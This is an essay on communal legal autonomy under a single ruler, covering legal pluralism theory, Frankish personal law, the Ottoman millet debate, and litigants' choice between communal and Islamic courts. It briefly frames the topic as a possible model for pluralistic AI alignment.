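# Communal legal autonomy under one sovereign: the historical record and its use as a model for AI-mediated value diversity

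## What it means for communities to have their own law under one ruler

Under communal legal autonomy, a ruler or state lets religious or ethnic communities live by their own laws in some matters but keeps control of the army, taxes and final decisions. Many empires used some version of it, and some present-day states still use it for marriage, divorce and inheritance. It raises the question of whether people who disagree about how to live can each follow their own community's law while a single power keeps the peace.

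Separate communal laws are appealing because they let a Catholic who holds that marriage lasts until death and a Muslim whose law provides for divorce live in the same street without either having to persuade or defeat the other. Difficulties arise when people quarrel with their own community's leaders, change religion or, as many do, marry, trade with or injure somebody from another community. Another difficulty is that the ruler, who has to settle what the communities cannot, generally has a religion and a law too.

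Writers on advanced AI have revived the idea of communal legal autonomy. People disagree about which values AI systems should serve, and research on "pluralistic alignment" looks for ways to make these systems serve people with different values instead of applying one averaged set. Some writers go further and propose that communities with different values govern themselves within a common framework, which an AI system might run or support.

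### Two senses of legal pluralism

Legal pluralism is the scholarly term for the wider phenomenon, in which one political territory has more than one body of law, each with its own authorities. In *Legal Pluralism*, the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry (1988) surveyed the research and traced its start to colonised parts of Africa, Asia and the Pacific, where anthropologists noticed that villagers lived under both their own law and European law. From the late 1970s, other scholars applied the idea to industrial countries and began finding plural law in factories and universities. Merry warned that if every body that makes rules and punishes people for breaking them has a "legal system", then virtually every society is legally plural, and the term may end up covering all social control.

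In a 1986 article called *What Is Legal Pluralism?*, the legal scholar John Griffiths drew the distinction that most later writers start from, between pluralism that the state grants and pluralism that exists without its permission. He was attacking what he called legal centralism, the belief that the state is the only proper source of law, and that its law should apply to everyone alike, exclude rival law and be administered by state institutions. In the granted kind, which Griffiths called weak, the sovereign commands different bodies of law for different groups, and all of them depend on the state's legal system. In the strong kind, separate legal orders operate side by side, and at least one of them does not depend on the state for its existence. *State, Society and the Relations Between Them* (Shahar, 2008) recounts Griffiths's example of strong pluralism, the New York garment trade,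 in which contractors, the union and the trade association regulated one another, partly by unwritten customs and expectations, without authorisation from any legislature.

Griffiths thought that only the strong kind should be called legal pluralism. He considered the weak kind merely "a feature of the arrangement of state law", like a commercial code that treats sales between merchants differently from other sales. His definition would exclude most arrangements in which a ruler recognises communities. Shahar reports that the Ottoman Empire's courts for its religious communities are a clear case of weak pluralism by Griffiths's definition.

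The legal scholar Gordon Woodman disputes the exclusion, and has the stronger argument. Woodman points out that state power is often effective, so state law can describe what happens to people as well as what lawyers write down. It would also be odd not to call it pluralism when one state applies Islamic marriage rules to some of its subjects, various customary rules to others and rules of English origin to the rest. A woman seeking a divorce in such a state may face a different law from her neighbour, regardless of who authorised it.

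Still, Griffiths's distinction matters to the communities. Rulers can narrow or take back powers they have granted. A community whose judges rely on the ruler's officers to enforce their judgments is in a weaker position than one whose members would obey anyway. Many communities are in both positions, because their courts existed before the ruler recognised them and could probably outlast the recognition. Shahar objects to Griffiths on roughly this ground, arguing that the boundary between state and non-state law is blurred, that people keep redrawing it, and that litigants cross it in either direction when it suits them.

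Historians also worry that the concept of legal pluralism may distort the past. *Legal Pluralism as a Category of Analysis* (Marglin and Letteney, 2024) introduces a set of essays that disagree on this point. Some contributors argue that the concept reveals things in the sources that a reader would otherwise miss. Others, including Caroline Humfress and Tamar Herzog, argue that it forces modern frameworks onto people who did not think in those terms. For communal autonomy, the obvious danger is seeing a designed system where a ruler had only made a series of separate bargains.

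### Law that follows the person

Most people today live mainly under territorial law, which applies to everyone within a border. Someone who dislikes it can, in principle, move. Personal law applies to people because of the community they belong to, wherever in the territory they live, and it usually governs marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. To come under a different personal law, someone has to join another community, if the communities and the ruler allow that.

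Communal jurisdiction is the authority of a community's own judges or leaders over its members in certain matters. It often accompanies personal law, but the two were separate in the Frankish empire of the early ninth century. *Roman Law in the regnum Italiae under the Emperor Lothar I (817-855)* (Esders 2022) describes a law book that scribes made shortly before 820, apparently at the monastery of Bobbio in northern Italy and most likely for a Frankish count. It contains the laws of the Ripuarian Franks, the Salian Franks, the Bavarians, the Alamans and the Burgundians, and a digest of Roman law. (The count presumably kept the law of the Lombards, the country's previous rulers, in another volume.) People who came before the count could answer according to the law of their birth, but the count who judged them was the ruler's official.

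Agobard, archbishop of Lyon, complained to the emperor Louis the Pious about subjects living under different laws in a tract of about 817 to 822, the *Book against the law of Gundobad*, which Courtney Booker translated in 2015. Agobard wrote that five men might walk or sit together and no two of them share a law. They might be devoted friends and fellow Christians, yet if one of them was taken to court, the law of Gundobad, an old Burgundian king, could keep the others from testifying for him. A man who committed an offence in a crowded market could clear himself by an oath even though the whole market had watched. Agobard was writing as an advocate, and his example of the five men is not a neutral description. But his complaint about witnesses shows a real problem with laws made for separate peoples, which work badly once the peoples mix.

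Guterman (1990), in *The Principle of the Personality of Law in the Germanic Kingdoms*, treats Agobard's five men as the high point of a system that began with the Germanic kingdoms of the fifth century and later gave way to territorial law. The early date is doubtful, because historians increasingly think that the first codes after Rome applied to everyone in a kingdom and that the right to one's own people's law appeared only in the seventh century.

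### The parts of an arrangement

Merry, following Griffiths, lists most of the practical problems that a ruler takes on by recognising several bodies of law. Any such arrangement needs a way to handle each of these problems.

- A rule of membership. Somebody has to say who is a Burgundian or a Catholic, and on what evidence. Birth is the usual starting point. In Frankish Italy, from the 820s, people disposing of property began to make a solemn declaration of the law they were born to.
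- A line between communal and common matters. Family law nearly always falls on the communal side. The ruler may also set limits within the communal side, as the British and the French did in Africa when they accepted customary law unless it was "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience" or clashed with a written law.
- A rule for mixed disputes, meaning disputes whose parties belong to different communities. The ruler can prefer the defendant's law, say, or the husband's, or can send all such cases to a court of the ruler's own.
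- A way out. A right of exit is the legal and practical ability to leave a community and its jurisdiction, and the two halves can come apart: a law may permit a departure that costs the person home and children. Merry mentions educated Africans under colonial rule who resented having to answer to African law when they would have preferred European law.
- An enforcer, the power above the communities that sets their limits and settles what they cannot.

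Perhaps the most awkward problem Merry raises is that someone has to tell a ruler what a community's law is before the ruler can apply it. Written codes help a little, but with unwritten law the answer depends on who gets asked. Merry recounts Francis Snyder's study of rice farmers in the Casamance region of Senegal, where Senegalese who knew European languages and customs explained local law to the colonisers. The Europeans accepted the versions that best fitted their own ideas about owning land. Snyder concluded that the colonial state had created the resulting "customary law", not found and adapted an old one. An enforcer that sets out only to respect a community's law can therefore end up helping to write it. It also ends up choosing who speaks for the community, which disadvantages any member who remembers the rule differently or wants it changed.

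### A marriage that one spouse's departure divides

Suppose a man and a woman marry under the law of their community and have children and some property. Then the wife leaves the community and the husband stays. Which law decides whether they are still married, who brings up the children, and who inherits from whom?

A married woman's legal position is simple until she leaves her community. If she joins another recognised community, she is a convert, and she may acquire a new law and new judges along with her new faith. If the regime accepts her conversion, any quarrel with her husband becomes a mixed dispute, between members of two communities. If she rejects the old community's authority without joining another, she is a dissenter, and a regime that assigns everyone to a community may still count her as a member of the old one.

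None of the regime's options is fully satisfactory. It can hold the couple to the law they married under. This respects what both spouses agreed to, but keeps the wife under an authority she has renounced. It can apply her new law, but then one spouse can change the terms of the marriage without the other's consent, and unhappy spouses have a reason to convert to get a friendlier court, a form of forum shopping. Applying the ruler's own law might avoid both objections, but only if the ruler has a law of marriage and it is not just the law of one more community. Or each community can judge its own member, in which case the wife may be divorced in one court and still married in the other. If she remarried, one court would treat the new marriage as lawful and the other as bigamy.

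A court could also rule differently on the marriage, the children and the inheritance. It could dissolve the marriage under the wife's new law, leave the children in the father's community, and bar her from inheriting because she no longer belongs to that community.

Early medieval rulers legislated on similar problems. Lombard law kept a free woman under a male guardian all her life, and she could not dispose of property without his consent. In 731 the Lombard king Liutprand ruled that a Lombard woman who married a Roman became a Roman herself, as did the children of the marriage. A Roman woman who married a Lombard took on Lombard law, but around 823 the emperor Lothar I let her return to the law of her birth when her husband died. He extended the same treatment to women of other peoples. Esders reads the measure as a way of freeing these widows from Lombard guardianship, and thinks it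 was prompted by a recent scandal in which a guardian had killed a non-Lombard widow. Both rules tied the change in a wife's law to her marriage or her husband's death, and neither provided for a wife who changed communities by her own decision while her husband was alive.

How the couple fares under a given regime depends on who assigns membership, whether the wife can contest the assignment, and what she could have done to dissent without leaving, such as refusing a ruling or appealing to an authority above the community's judges. It also depends on what conversion changes and from what date, whether it changes anything for the children (who did not convert), and who hears the mixed dispute that follows.

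It also depends on whether the enforcer is neutral, which is harder to judge than the rest because few rulers admit to bias. One rough test is to reverse the case, so that the wife leaves the second community for the first, or the husband leaves instead of the wife. If the answers change when only the names have changed, the enforcer favours somebody. Partiality can be open, as when a ruler ranks the communities by law, but it can also look like good sense. To end the confusion over witnesses, Agobard asked Louis, a Frank, to move the followers of Gundobad's law to Frankish law, and he assured the emperor that they would gain in standing.

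## How the Ottoman Empire governed Christians and Jews, 1453 to 1800

The Ottoman sultans openly ranked their subjects by religion, yet their empire is the standard example of communities living side by side under their own laws. The empire began around 1300 as a small Turkish principality in north-western Anatolia. In 1453 Sultan Mehmed II captured Constantinople, now Istanbul, the seat of the patriarch who led the Greek Orthodox Church. A Muslim minority then ruled a mostly Christian population. The conquest of Syria and Egypt in 1516 and 1517 gave the empire a Muslim majority, but Christians and Jews still made up about a third of the population.

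### Protected subjects

Christians and Jews lived in the empire as dhimmis, non-Muslims whom Islamic law protected in return for paying a special tax and accepting a lower status. *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (Braude, 2014) describes the relationship as a contract between a Muslim ruler and his non-Muslim subjects. In theory, it was open only to Jews, Christians and the Sabians, a group whose identity is uncertain, while polytheists had to convert or die. But early Muslim rulers conquered far more Zoroastrians and Hindus than they could convert, so it was convenient to count them as Sabians.

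The ruler promised dhimmis safety and freedom of worship. In return they paid a poll tax, the cizye, and, under the Ottomans, higher customs duties than Muslims. The traditional rules banned church bells and public religious processions. Dhimmis could repair existing churches and synagogues but not build new ones, and these buildings had to be lower than mosques. The rules on testimony in court also favoured Muslims. Braude does not think anyone can say whether dhimmis or Muslims carried the heavier tax burden overall, because the terms kept changing and Muslims in theory owed a tithe.

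The Ottomans left Christian and Jewish communities to run their own worship and schools and apply their own law of marriage, divorce and inheritance, often under their clergy. Braude calls this "benign neglect" at best. The reason was partly theological, since Muslims regarded Judaism and Christianity as faulty versions of the revelation that Islam had preserved intact. But much of the practice came from pre-Islamic Persia, whose kings had given a good deal of autonomy to Jews and heretical Christians fleeing the Byzantine Empire.

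Nobody could stop the sultan from breaking the contract. From the late fourteenth century until the seventeenth, his agents took perhaps one boy in forty, mainly from Christian villages in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers or administrators, although Islamic law forbade the forced conversion of Christians in settled Muslim territory. Some of the boys rose to high office. Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, born an Orthodox Serb, served three sultans as chief minister. Mehmed II also deported Greeks, Jews, Armenians and Turks to repopulate his new capital. Braude thinks these deportations shaped Armenian and Jewish attitudes to the empire much more than the communal arrangements did.

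### The theory of three millets

For much of the twentieth century, scholars believed that the sultans had governed their dhimmis (protected non-Muslim subjects) through a "millet system". Alford Carleton proposed the theory in 1937, and H.A.R. Gibb and Harold Bowen popularised it in 1957. According to the theory, as Masayuki Ueno summarises it in *Burying the Millet System*, the empire sorted Christians and Jews into three religious communities, called millets, regardless of ethnicity. Each governed itself under the Orthodox patriarch, the Armenian patriarch or the chief rabbi in Istanbul. The system supposedly lasted from the mid-fifteenth century until the early twentieth.

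According to the theory's founding story, Mehmed II installed a monk named Gennadios Scholarios as patriarch in 1454 and gave him a charter. *The Ecumenical Patriarchate of Constantinople* (Sfondiles 2019) lists the privileges older historians thought it contained. The state would respect freedom of conscience and leave church discipline alone, as long as the Church paid its taxes and committed no treason. The patriarch and his bishops would hold the Church's property and have sole jurisdiction over the marriages, divorces and inheritances of Orthodox Christians. Historians believed Mehmed had made similar grants to the Armenians and the Jews.

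Nobody has found the charter, and the agreement may only have been oral. In 1982 Braude argued that the founding stories of all three communities were myths, in which later generations projected nineteenth-century conditions onto Mehmed's reign. The Armenians had no patriarchate in Constantinople before the conquest, and their church had its main centres outside the empire. The patriarchate that grew up in Istanbul met indifference and even opposition from the Armenians it was supposed to lead. The chief rabbi's authority probably never reached beyond Istanbul, and the office did not survive the arrival of large numbers of Spanish and Portuguese Jews in the early sixteenth century.

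Braude concluded that there had been no system, only "a set of arrangements, largely local, with considerable variation over time and place". Later historians have disagreed about how much of the old concept to keep. Sfondiles reports that Daniel Goffman would keep using the word millet, provided historians specify the time and place they mean. Halil İnalcık divided the history of the Orthodox under Ottoman rule into four periods, and only the one that began in the mid-nineteenth century looks much like the old concept.

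### What the registers show

Ueno has since questioned whether the theory fits even the nineteenth century. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Millet in Ottoman documents* (2026) summarises Ueno's study of how officials used the word *millet* from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. The main evidence comes from the registers of the bishops' taxation office, part of the empire's finance department, where clerks copied the charters of senior Christian clergy and related orders. Historians know of 37 such registers, mostly from the early eighteenth to the early nineteenth century. Ueno traced their wording over more than a hundred years and compared it with dictionaries, court records and a long seventeenth-century travelogue.

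Throughout the eighteenth century, Ottoman scribes used the word taife, not millet, in the clause of each charter that defined whom a patriarch governed. Taife was a general word for a group and could also mean the members of a profession. This suggests that millet was not the official name for a self-governing religious community. Scribes did use millet occasionally, either for a religion such as Islam or Christianity or for a people with a common origin, language and culture, but the word conferred no status. In 1722 the government refused legitimate status to the Maronites, a Christian community of the eastern Mediterranean, but in 1758 its scribes still wrote of the "Maronite millet".

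The word "millet" became common in the Armenian documents only after about 1805, and it stayed rare in the registers in orders about the Orthodox. Ueno suggests that scribes were copying the language of the petitions they received. By then the word implied a nation. This suited the Armenian patriarchate, which was losing members to Catholicism, but it was dangerous for the Orthodox patriarchate, whose Greek and Serbian members were in revolt. The explanation is partly conjecture, but it accounts for the difference between the two churches, which a government policy of labelling communities would not.

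A study of one word cannot settle the matter alone, since a government can run a uniform system without naming it. Stronger evidence against the theory is that the registers contain no comparable charters for Jewish religious officials, because the empire made no such arrangement with them until the 1830s. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno 2025) recounts how the city's Jews chose their own chief rabbi, without a charter from the sultan, until they petitioned for recognition and received it in 1835. One of the theory's three official heads therefore did not exist for nearly four centuries.

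### What the government wanted from the clergy

Ueno attributes the arrangements to the government's changing needs. Until the late seventeenth century, the government mainly wanted money from the church networks. Patriarchs and bishops paid for their positions, and the sultans gave them limited powers in return but had no particular wish to make them stronger.

That changed in the 1690s, during a long and unsuccessful war against an alliance of Catholic powers. Ottoman officials came to see conversion to Catholicism as a threat and looked to the Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs to prevent it. They extended the patriarchs' territory and encouraged them to monitor their congregations. In 1766 and 1767 the Orthodox patriarchate in Istanbul absorbed the separate churches of Peć and Ohrid, which had served many Serbs and Bulgarians. This put those Christians under a mostly Greek hierarchy.

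Ottoman policy toward Catholics was not consistent. In 1745 the government issued a charter making Kyrillos Tanas, a Catholic, the Orthodox patriarch of Antioch, although he did not keep the office for long (Çolak, *When a Catholic is invested as the Orthodox patriarch of Antioch*). Braude credits the Ottomans with an exceptional willingness to admit missionaries who worked only among fellow Christians. That is hard to reconcile with the prohibition on Catholic missions that Ueno describes, at least for the eighteenth century.

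From the mid-nineteenth century, the government began to worry that the clergy might give foreign powers a pretext to intervene. Ueno's *In Pursuit of Laicized Urban Administration* (2022) finds that late nineteenth-century officials were warier of clergymen than of laymen and wanted to cut the clergy's ties with neighbourhood administration. By then the state was treating its non-Muslim communities more uniformly, which Ueno attributes to the suspicion of non-Muslims that followed the Greek revolt of 1821 rather than to tolerance.

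### What a charter allowed a patriarch to do

A patriarch held office under a berat, the kind of charter the sultan issued to all his officials. According to Sfondiles, a synod of senior bishops, most of them from around Istanbul, elected a candidate and submitted his name to the government, which could reject it, as it did in 1707. The candidate then had to pay a fee to the treasury before the sultan granted the charter.

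Besides the fee, a charter dated 1662 required the patriarch to provide daily meat for a regiment called the Gardeners, at a cost of 300,000 akçe (small silver coins) a year. In exchange, he received authority over the Orthodox of a large territory, except those under the churches of Alexandria, Antioch, Jerusalem, Cyprus, Ohrid or Peć. State officials were not to interfere with the armed agents he appointed to collect his taxes.

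This charter survives only in Greek, and the historian Elif Bayraktar Tellan suspects that several clauses, including the one about armed agents, date from later. Paraskevas Konortas accepts the document, and can point to a charter of 1604 in which a provincial bishop already had such agents. The 1604 charter is good evidence for that clause but weaker evidence for the others.

The papers of the bishops' taxation office contain more information about ordinary priests and parishioners. Mutafova (2022) uses them in *Penalties and Sanctions Imposed Upon Orthodox Priests and Parishioners in the Balkans* to reconstruct what bishops could do.

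- If a priest refused to pay the dues that the Church collected for the state, the bishop could dismiss him, cut his hair as a sign that he was no longer a cleric, and give his church to somebody else. More than fifty documents from 1686 to 1728 repeat the penalty.
- A Christian who wanted to marry, or to leave his wife, needed the bishop's permission. Marriages carried a fee, and nobody could marry more than three times.
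- The bishop could excommunicate laypeople, who then could not marry in church or have a church funeral.
- When a priest, monk or nun had to be arrested, the bishop carried out the arrest, with a court's permission.

The state supported these powers largely by ordering its own officials not to interfere. Judges and local officers were not to obstruct letters of excommunication, make priests marry couples of the officers' choosing, or harass priests into burying people who had died excommunicated. Evidently some officials did all of these things, and patriarchs were still complaining about such pressure in 1779. Mutafova takes the documents as convincing proof that bishops excommunicated people. Bishops probably did, but many of the documents are patriarchs' petitions written in stock phrases, which are better evidence of what the Church asked for than of how often bishops got it.

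An order of 1741 makes the government's own interest fairly clear. In the district of Ruschuk, now Ruse in Bulgaria, some Orthodox Christians had not paid the bishop's marriage fees and had got priests to marry them without his permission. In the order, the government complained that they had broken the old marriage rules and caused a shortfall in tax revenue.

The bishops already held some of this authority before the Ottoman conquest. In the last two centuries of Byzantine rule, church courts had been taking over the work of the emperor's courts, and Mutafova thinks Mehmed II in effect legitimised an existing situation. These courts continued to apply Byzantine law, even in Serbia and Bulgaria. The legal historian Nikolaos Pantazopoulos considered this law alien to the outlook of the people who applied it.

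A patriarch who held a charter could still be executed or lose his office. The Ottomans hanged two serving patriarchs for treason in the 1650s, and in 1659 they hanged a retired one for supposedly baptising a Muslim, according to Sfondiles. The government granted patriarchs life tenure in 1714, but Paisios II, whose petitions Mutafova quotes, held the office four separate times between 1726 and 1752.

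### The case for negotiated toleration

The sociologist Karen Barkey accepts much of this history and still regards Ottoman rule as a success. Barkey and Gavrilis (2016), in *The Ottoman Millet System*, argue that the sultans recognised they could not and should not make all their subjects alike, so they negotiated with the heads of the religious communities case by case. The communities survived through this extensive bargaining and a general policy of toleration. Barkey and Gavrilis concede that later writers idealised the system, and that it kept minorities under state control as well as giving them autonomy.

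The comparison with Christian Europe supports their view. After Spain expelled its Jews in 1492, most Christian rulers refused them entry, while the Ottomans admitted thousands. Braude notes that these Jews were the only dhimmis who had chosen to become Ottoman subjects. He also argues that Muslim rule preserved more varieties of Christianity than Christian rule did, because it kept one church from suppressing another. In the eighteenth century even the Catholic Habsburgs, who had long refused to tolerate other faiths, copied Ottoman policy when they opened the port of Trieste to merchants of every religion.

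The sultans' motives weaken Barkey's argument less than they may seem to, because a ruler who protects a church for the money it pays him is still protecting it, and that protection may be more dependable than protection based on goodwill. Her account of ad hoc negotiation is also quite close to Braude's set of arrangements. Ueno objects to explaining Ottoman policy by tolerance at all, arguing that the government's need for revenue and security explains the changes better.

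Calling the arrangement a success raises two more serious problems. First, a community's survival does not show how its members fared. The sultan bargained with patriarchs, and what a patriarch won, such as the freedom to excommunicate, could come at a parishioner's expense. Second, the state allowed conversion only in some directions. A Christian could become a Muslim, and the state forced boys taken in the levy to do so, but a cleric suspected of helping a Muslim become a Christian could be hanged. From the 1690s the government also opposed conversion from the Orthodox or Armenian church to the Catholic one. Muslims of a rival sect could not appeal to the dhimmi contract, because it covered only non-Muslims. Barkey's case is sound on how communities lasted under an empire, but it does not establish that the empire was fair to dissenters or converts.

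### Why the millet system outlived its critics

Political scientists and sociologists kept citing the millet system long after historians had begun to doubt it. Ueno partly blames historians, because they had not thoroughly worked out what arrangements the empire made with non-Muslim clergy, especially in its later centuries. Scholars in other fields therefore had no equally clear account to replace the theory.

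The theory was also useful because minorities scattered among other people cannot easily have their own territory, and the Ottoman Empire seemed to show that they could govern themselves without one. The philosopher Will Kymlicka made the empire a familiar example in debates about group rights. Braude adds that communal wars in former Ottoman lands, from Yugoslavia to Iraq, made people nostalgic for the stability of the sultans' rule. Some writers still idealise the system. Bor (2025) cites as proof of its success that Muslims and non-Muslims "did not experience hardships in living together", but the deportations and the levy of boys refute this.

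Even in the corrected history, Christian and Jewish communities had real autonomy. Orthodox bishops controlled church marriage and burial, applied a law older than the empire, and could call on the sultan's orders for support. But the sultans recognised authorities who were useful to them, charged the Christian clergy for the recognition, and strengthened or restrained these authorities as their own needs changed, rather than designing one constitution for three equal communities. Jews had no chartered head for most of the period. A community's autonomy therefore depended on its location and on what the government wanted at the time.

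The old theory also overstated a community's control over its members. An Orthodox couple who could not get the bishop's permission, or did not want to pay his fee, could take their marriage or divorce to a kadi, a judge the sultan appointed to apply Islamic and sultanic law. Mutafova shows that patriarchs repeatedly complained about this, partly because the Church lost the fee.

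## Choosing a court in the Ottoman Empire, 1600 to 1850

In many civil matters, the empire's Christians and Jews could choose between their own community's court and an Islamic one. The Orthodox couples who went to a kadi to avoid their bishop were using this choice. Muslims, whom the law ranked above Christians and Jews, had to use an Islamic court. The choice was very useful in a dispute with a fellow Christian or Jew, but a dispute with a Muslim had to go to an Islamic court.

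### Who could go where

Kuran (2004), in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East’s Religious Minorities*, traces the rules to the Pact of Umar, a text that tradition credits to an early caliph, although no known version is older than the ninth century. Under the Ottomans they worked roughly like this:

- Muslim officials handled all crimes, whatever the religion of the accused or the victim.
- Muslims had to take their civil disputes to a kadi if they wanted a binding judgment.
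- A civil dispute between a Muslim and a Christian or Jew also went to the kadi, because Muslims had to live by Islamic law.
- Two members of the same non-Muslim community could take a civil dispute to their own court or to the kadi.
- A Christian and a Jew who fell out with each other usually went to the kadi, because each expected the other's court to be partial.

Plaintiffs could also choose among kadis. Seventeenth-century Istanbul had sixteen Islamic courts, and nobody had to use the nearest one. *Judicial Biases in Ottoman Istanbul* (Kuran and Lustig 2012) points out that kadis earned part of their income from fees, often a percentage of the sum in dispute, so they had a reason to please plaintiffs. A litigant who lost had no regular court of appeal and could only petition the sultan.

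When the parties chose a court mattered as much as which court they chose. Suppose two Jewish merchants formed a partnership under Jewish law and later quarrelled over the profits. The partner who would do better under Islamic law could take the case to the kadi without the other's consent, and the kadi would apply Islamic law. If they had registered the partnership with the kadi at the start, they could move the case elsewhere only if both agreed. A contract under communal law was therefore less secure than one registered with the kadi. Kuran thinks this is one reason Jewish traders routinely used Islamic partnerships even among themselves. Islamic partnerships were also more flexible than the nearest Jewish equivalent, and the kadi could enforce his judgments, while most communal courts could enforce theirs only through religious penalties.

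### Whose word counted

A Muslim could testify against anyone, but a Christian or Jew could testify only against other non-Muslims. Jurists justified the rule by saying that non-Muslims lacked the good character required of a credible witness. The Hanafi school of Islamic law, which the Ottomans followed, accepted non-Muslims' testimony against one another partly because they did most of their business among themselves.

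The rule that non-Muslims could not testify against Muslims was a serious handicap because courts gave more weight to witnesses than to documents. A written contract was useful mainly because it named the people who could confirm what the parties had agreed. A Christian who lent money to a Muslim therefore needed Muslim witnesses from the start, and some people made a living as witnesses for hire.

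In strict doctrine, visiting European merchants were even worse off, since as foreigners they could not testify even against Ottoman Christians. The sultans made exceptions because they wanted customs revenue and peace with Venice. *Ottoman Justice and Political Economy of Empires* (Stefini 2025) describes a 1517 agreement that let Venetians bring any non-Muslim witness against an Ottoman non-Muslim. Ebussuud, the empire's chief jurist in the mid-sixteenth century, called the provision illegitimate and blamed ignorant scribes for it, but the courts came to apply it anyway. Later agreements required anyone who sued a Venetian over business to produce a kadi's document, so witnesses alone, even Muslim ones, were no longer enough. The sultans reserved these concessions for Europeans, so their own Christian and Jewish subjects had less protection in a suit against a Muslim than a visiting Venetian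 did.

### The Istanbul trials

European travellers described the kadis' courts as rigged against Christians, but many modern historians who know the records have found no such bias. To test this, Kuran and Lustig collected 10,080 entries from fifteen registers kept between 1602 and 1697 by two Istanbul courts, one in the port district of Galata and the other near the Grand Bazaar. Most of the entries record contracts and settlements, but 2,282 are commercial trials. For each trial, a scribe noted the religion of the parties, the subject, the evidence and the verdict.

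The table covers the 2,227 trials in which both parties were Muslim, Christian or Jewish, leaving out foreigners, Roma and recent converts.

| Plaintiff | Against a Muslim | Against a Christian | Against a Jew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1,413 suits, 59.0% won | 224 suits, 57.6% won | 41 suits, 65.9% won |
| Christian | 96 suits, 71.9% won | 377 suits, 59.4% won | 7 suits, 57.1% won |
| Jewish | 20 suits, 65.0% won | 29 suits, 55.2% won | 20 suits, 70.0% won |

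Christians who sued Muslims won more often than Muslims who sued Christians, and more often than Christians who sued each other. From these results, the kadis seem to have favoured Christians. There are too few cases involving Jews to conclude much about them.

Kuran and Lustig argue that Christians expected unfair treatment, so they settled or dropped most of their claims against Muslims and went to court only with the strongest ones.

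Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christians have 100 claims against Muslims and Muslims have 100 against Christians, and that half of each group's claims are strong and half are doubtful. The court leans towards Muslims, so a Muslim plaintiff has a 90 percent chance of winning with a strong claim and 60 percent with a doubtful one, while a Christian plaintiff has 80 percent and 20 percent. People sue only when they are more likely to win than to lose. The Muslims therefore bring all 100 of their claims and win 75. The Christians bring only their 50 strong claims and win 40, or 80 percent. If they had brought all 100, they would have won 50. A historian reading the registers would see Christian plaintiffs winning more often than Muslim ones, even though the court treated them worse on both kinds of claim.

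The numbers of suits fit this account. Muslims brought 224 suits against Christians, and Christians brought 96 against Muslims. If people had quarrelled and sued without regard to religion, the two numbers should have been about equal.

But the number of suits may have a simpler explanation. About two-thirds of the trials between Muslims and Christians concerned debt. In the seventeenth century Muslims lent to Christians more often than Christians lent to Muslims, and the plaintiff in a debt case is usually the lender. Kuran and Lustig acknowledge in a footnote that the win rates of Christian and Muslim plaintiffs did not differ reliably in debt cases, so their usual sign of selection is missing from the largest category of mixed disputes. However, Christians brought only about fifty of these debt suits, so Kuran and Lustig could easily have missed a moderate difference.

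The argument also does not easily distinguish a court that was biased from one that was only believed to be. If the kadis had been fair but Christians believed otherwise, Christians would still have brought only their strongest claims and won most of them. Kuran and Lustig concede that a court's fairness cannot be worked out from win rates alone, because disputes settled out of court left no record.

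Their figures for state officials raise the same difficulty. Ordinary subjects won 86 percent of their 80 suits against officials, while officials won 31 percent of their 68 suits against subjects. Kuran and Lustig again attribute this to selection: the kadis depended on the sultan, so only subjects with excellent cases would risk suing. That is plausible, but subjects brought slightly more of these suits than officials did, which would be surprising if subjects were afraid to sue. The figures are also consistent with kadis protecting ordinary people from tax collectors.

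Documents were the best protection available. Plaintiffs won 84 percent of trials in which only they produced a document, and 7 percent of those in which only the defendant did. Yet documents appeared in only about 15 percent of trials. Registering a contract cost a skilled worker between one and three days' pay, and few people could read. When Kuran and Lustig controlled for the subject of the dispute and the presence of officials, a non-Muslim's odds of winning were still about 1.7 times as high against a Muslim as against another non-Muslim. The estimate fell to about 1.5 and lost statistical significance when they controlled for documents, but it recovered when they added witnesses. They interpreted the fall as a sign that written proof made Christians less afraid to sue.

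The testimony rule is much better evidence of bias than the win rates. In 1,413 trials between Muslims, no Christian or Jewish witness appears, while more than half the witnesses in trials between Christians were Muslim. Kuran and Lustig conclude that the courts followed the rule strictly. They may be overstating this slightly, because sixteen Christian witnesses do appear in suits that Christians brought against Muslims, and the published figures do not show which side called them. Even so, the law put non-Muslims at a disadvantage, whatever individual kadis thought of them. We cannot learn from the trials how many good claims Christians gave up because of it.

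### Taking the family to the kadi

Christians and Jews took even marriage and inheritance cases to the kadi, although these matters were supposed to be central to communal autonomy. In *Dhimmīs in the Muslim Court*, Al-Qattan (1999) collected several thousand cases involving non-Muslims from a hundred volumes of Damascus court registers, dating from about 1775 to 1860. Cases within a single community outnumbered cases between communities by about two to one, so most of these people chose to use the Islamic court.

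Some of the non-Muslims who used the kadi's court had clearly not broken with their community. In 1783 a Jewish woman seeking a divorce came to the kadi with her father and the elder of the Jewish neighbourhood. A priest used the court in 1806 to record a sale of household goods between himself and his wife. In 1823 a Christian man complained that his wife refused to sleep with him although he had paid her the marriage gift that Islamic law requires. He could not prove his case, and the kadi ordered him to stop harassing her.

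Women could often inherit more through the kadi's court than under their own community's law. Under traditional Jewish law, a daughter inherited nothing from a father who left a son and no will, though the estate had to support her until she grew up or married. A widow received only maintenance. Greek Orthodox practice usually excluded daughters as well. Islamic law guaranteed a daughter half of what a son received, so a Jewish daughter with one brother could go to the kadi's court and claim a third of what the children shared, instead of only maintenance. Kuran cites a Jewish woman in Damascus who in 1783 successfully sued her male relatives for the share of her dead son's estate that Islamic law gave her.

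*Legal Plurality in Family Law*, a University of Maryland dissertation, compares the registers of Istanbul's Islamic courts with those of the patriarch's court in the late seventeenth century. It reports that among Greek Orthodox seeking a divorce, mostly men used the kadi's court. Women preferred the patriarch's court, where the bishops treated them more leniently and some of the rulings on divorce suited them better. So a second court did not reliably help the weaker spouse. It helped daughters seeking an inheritance, but it could also let an Orthodox husband get a divorce that his wife's Church would have refused.

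Many of those who obtained a divorce from the kadi then took the document to the patriarch's court and asked the bishops to approve it, presumably because they wanted to remarry in church. The state accepted the kadi's judgment, but neighbours and the priest did not consider it enough. Historians who had read only the Islamic registers had assumed that these people had abandoned the Church's court.

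Communal leaders tried hard to keep their members away from the kadi. Rabbis had complained about Jews going to kadis since at least the twelfth century, and in the sixteenth, bishops in Bulgaria asked the government in Istanbul to stop local kadis from soliciting cases from Christians. Leaders could shun or excommunicate members who went. These threats probably deterred some people, but the patriarch's court in Istanbul tended to forgive members who came back, and kadis rarely turned non-Muslims away.

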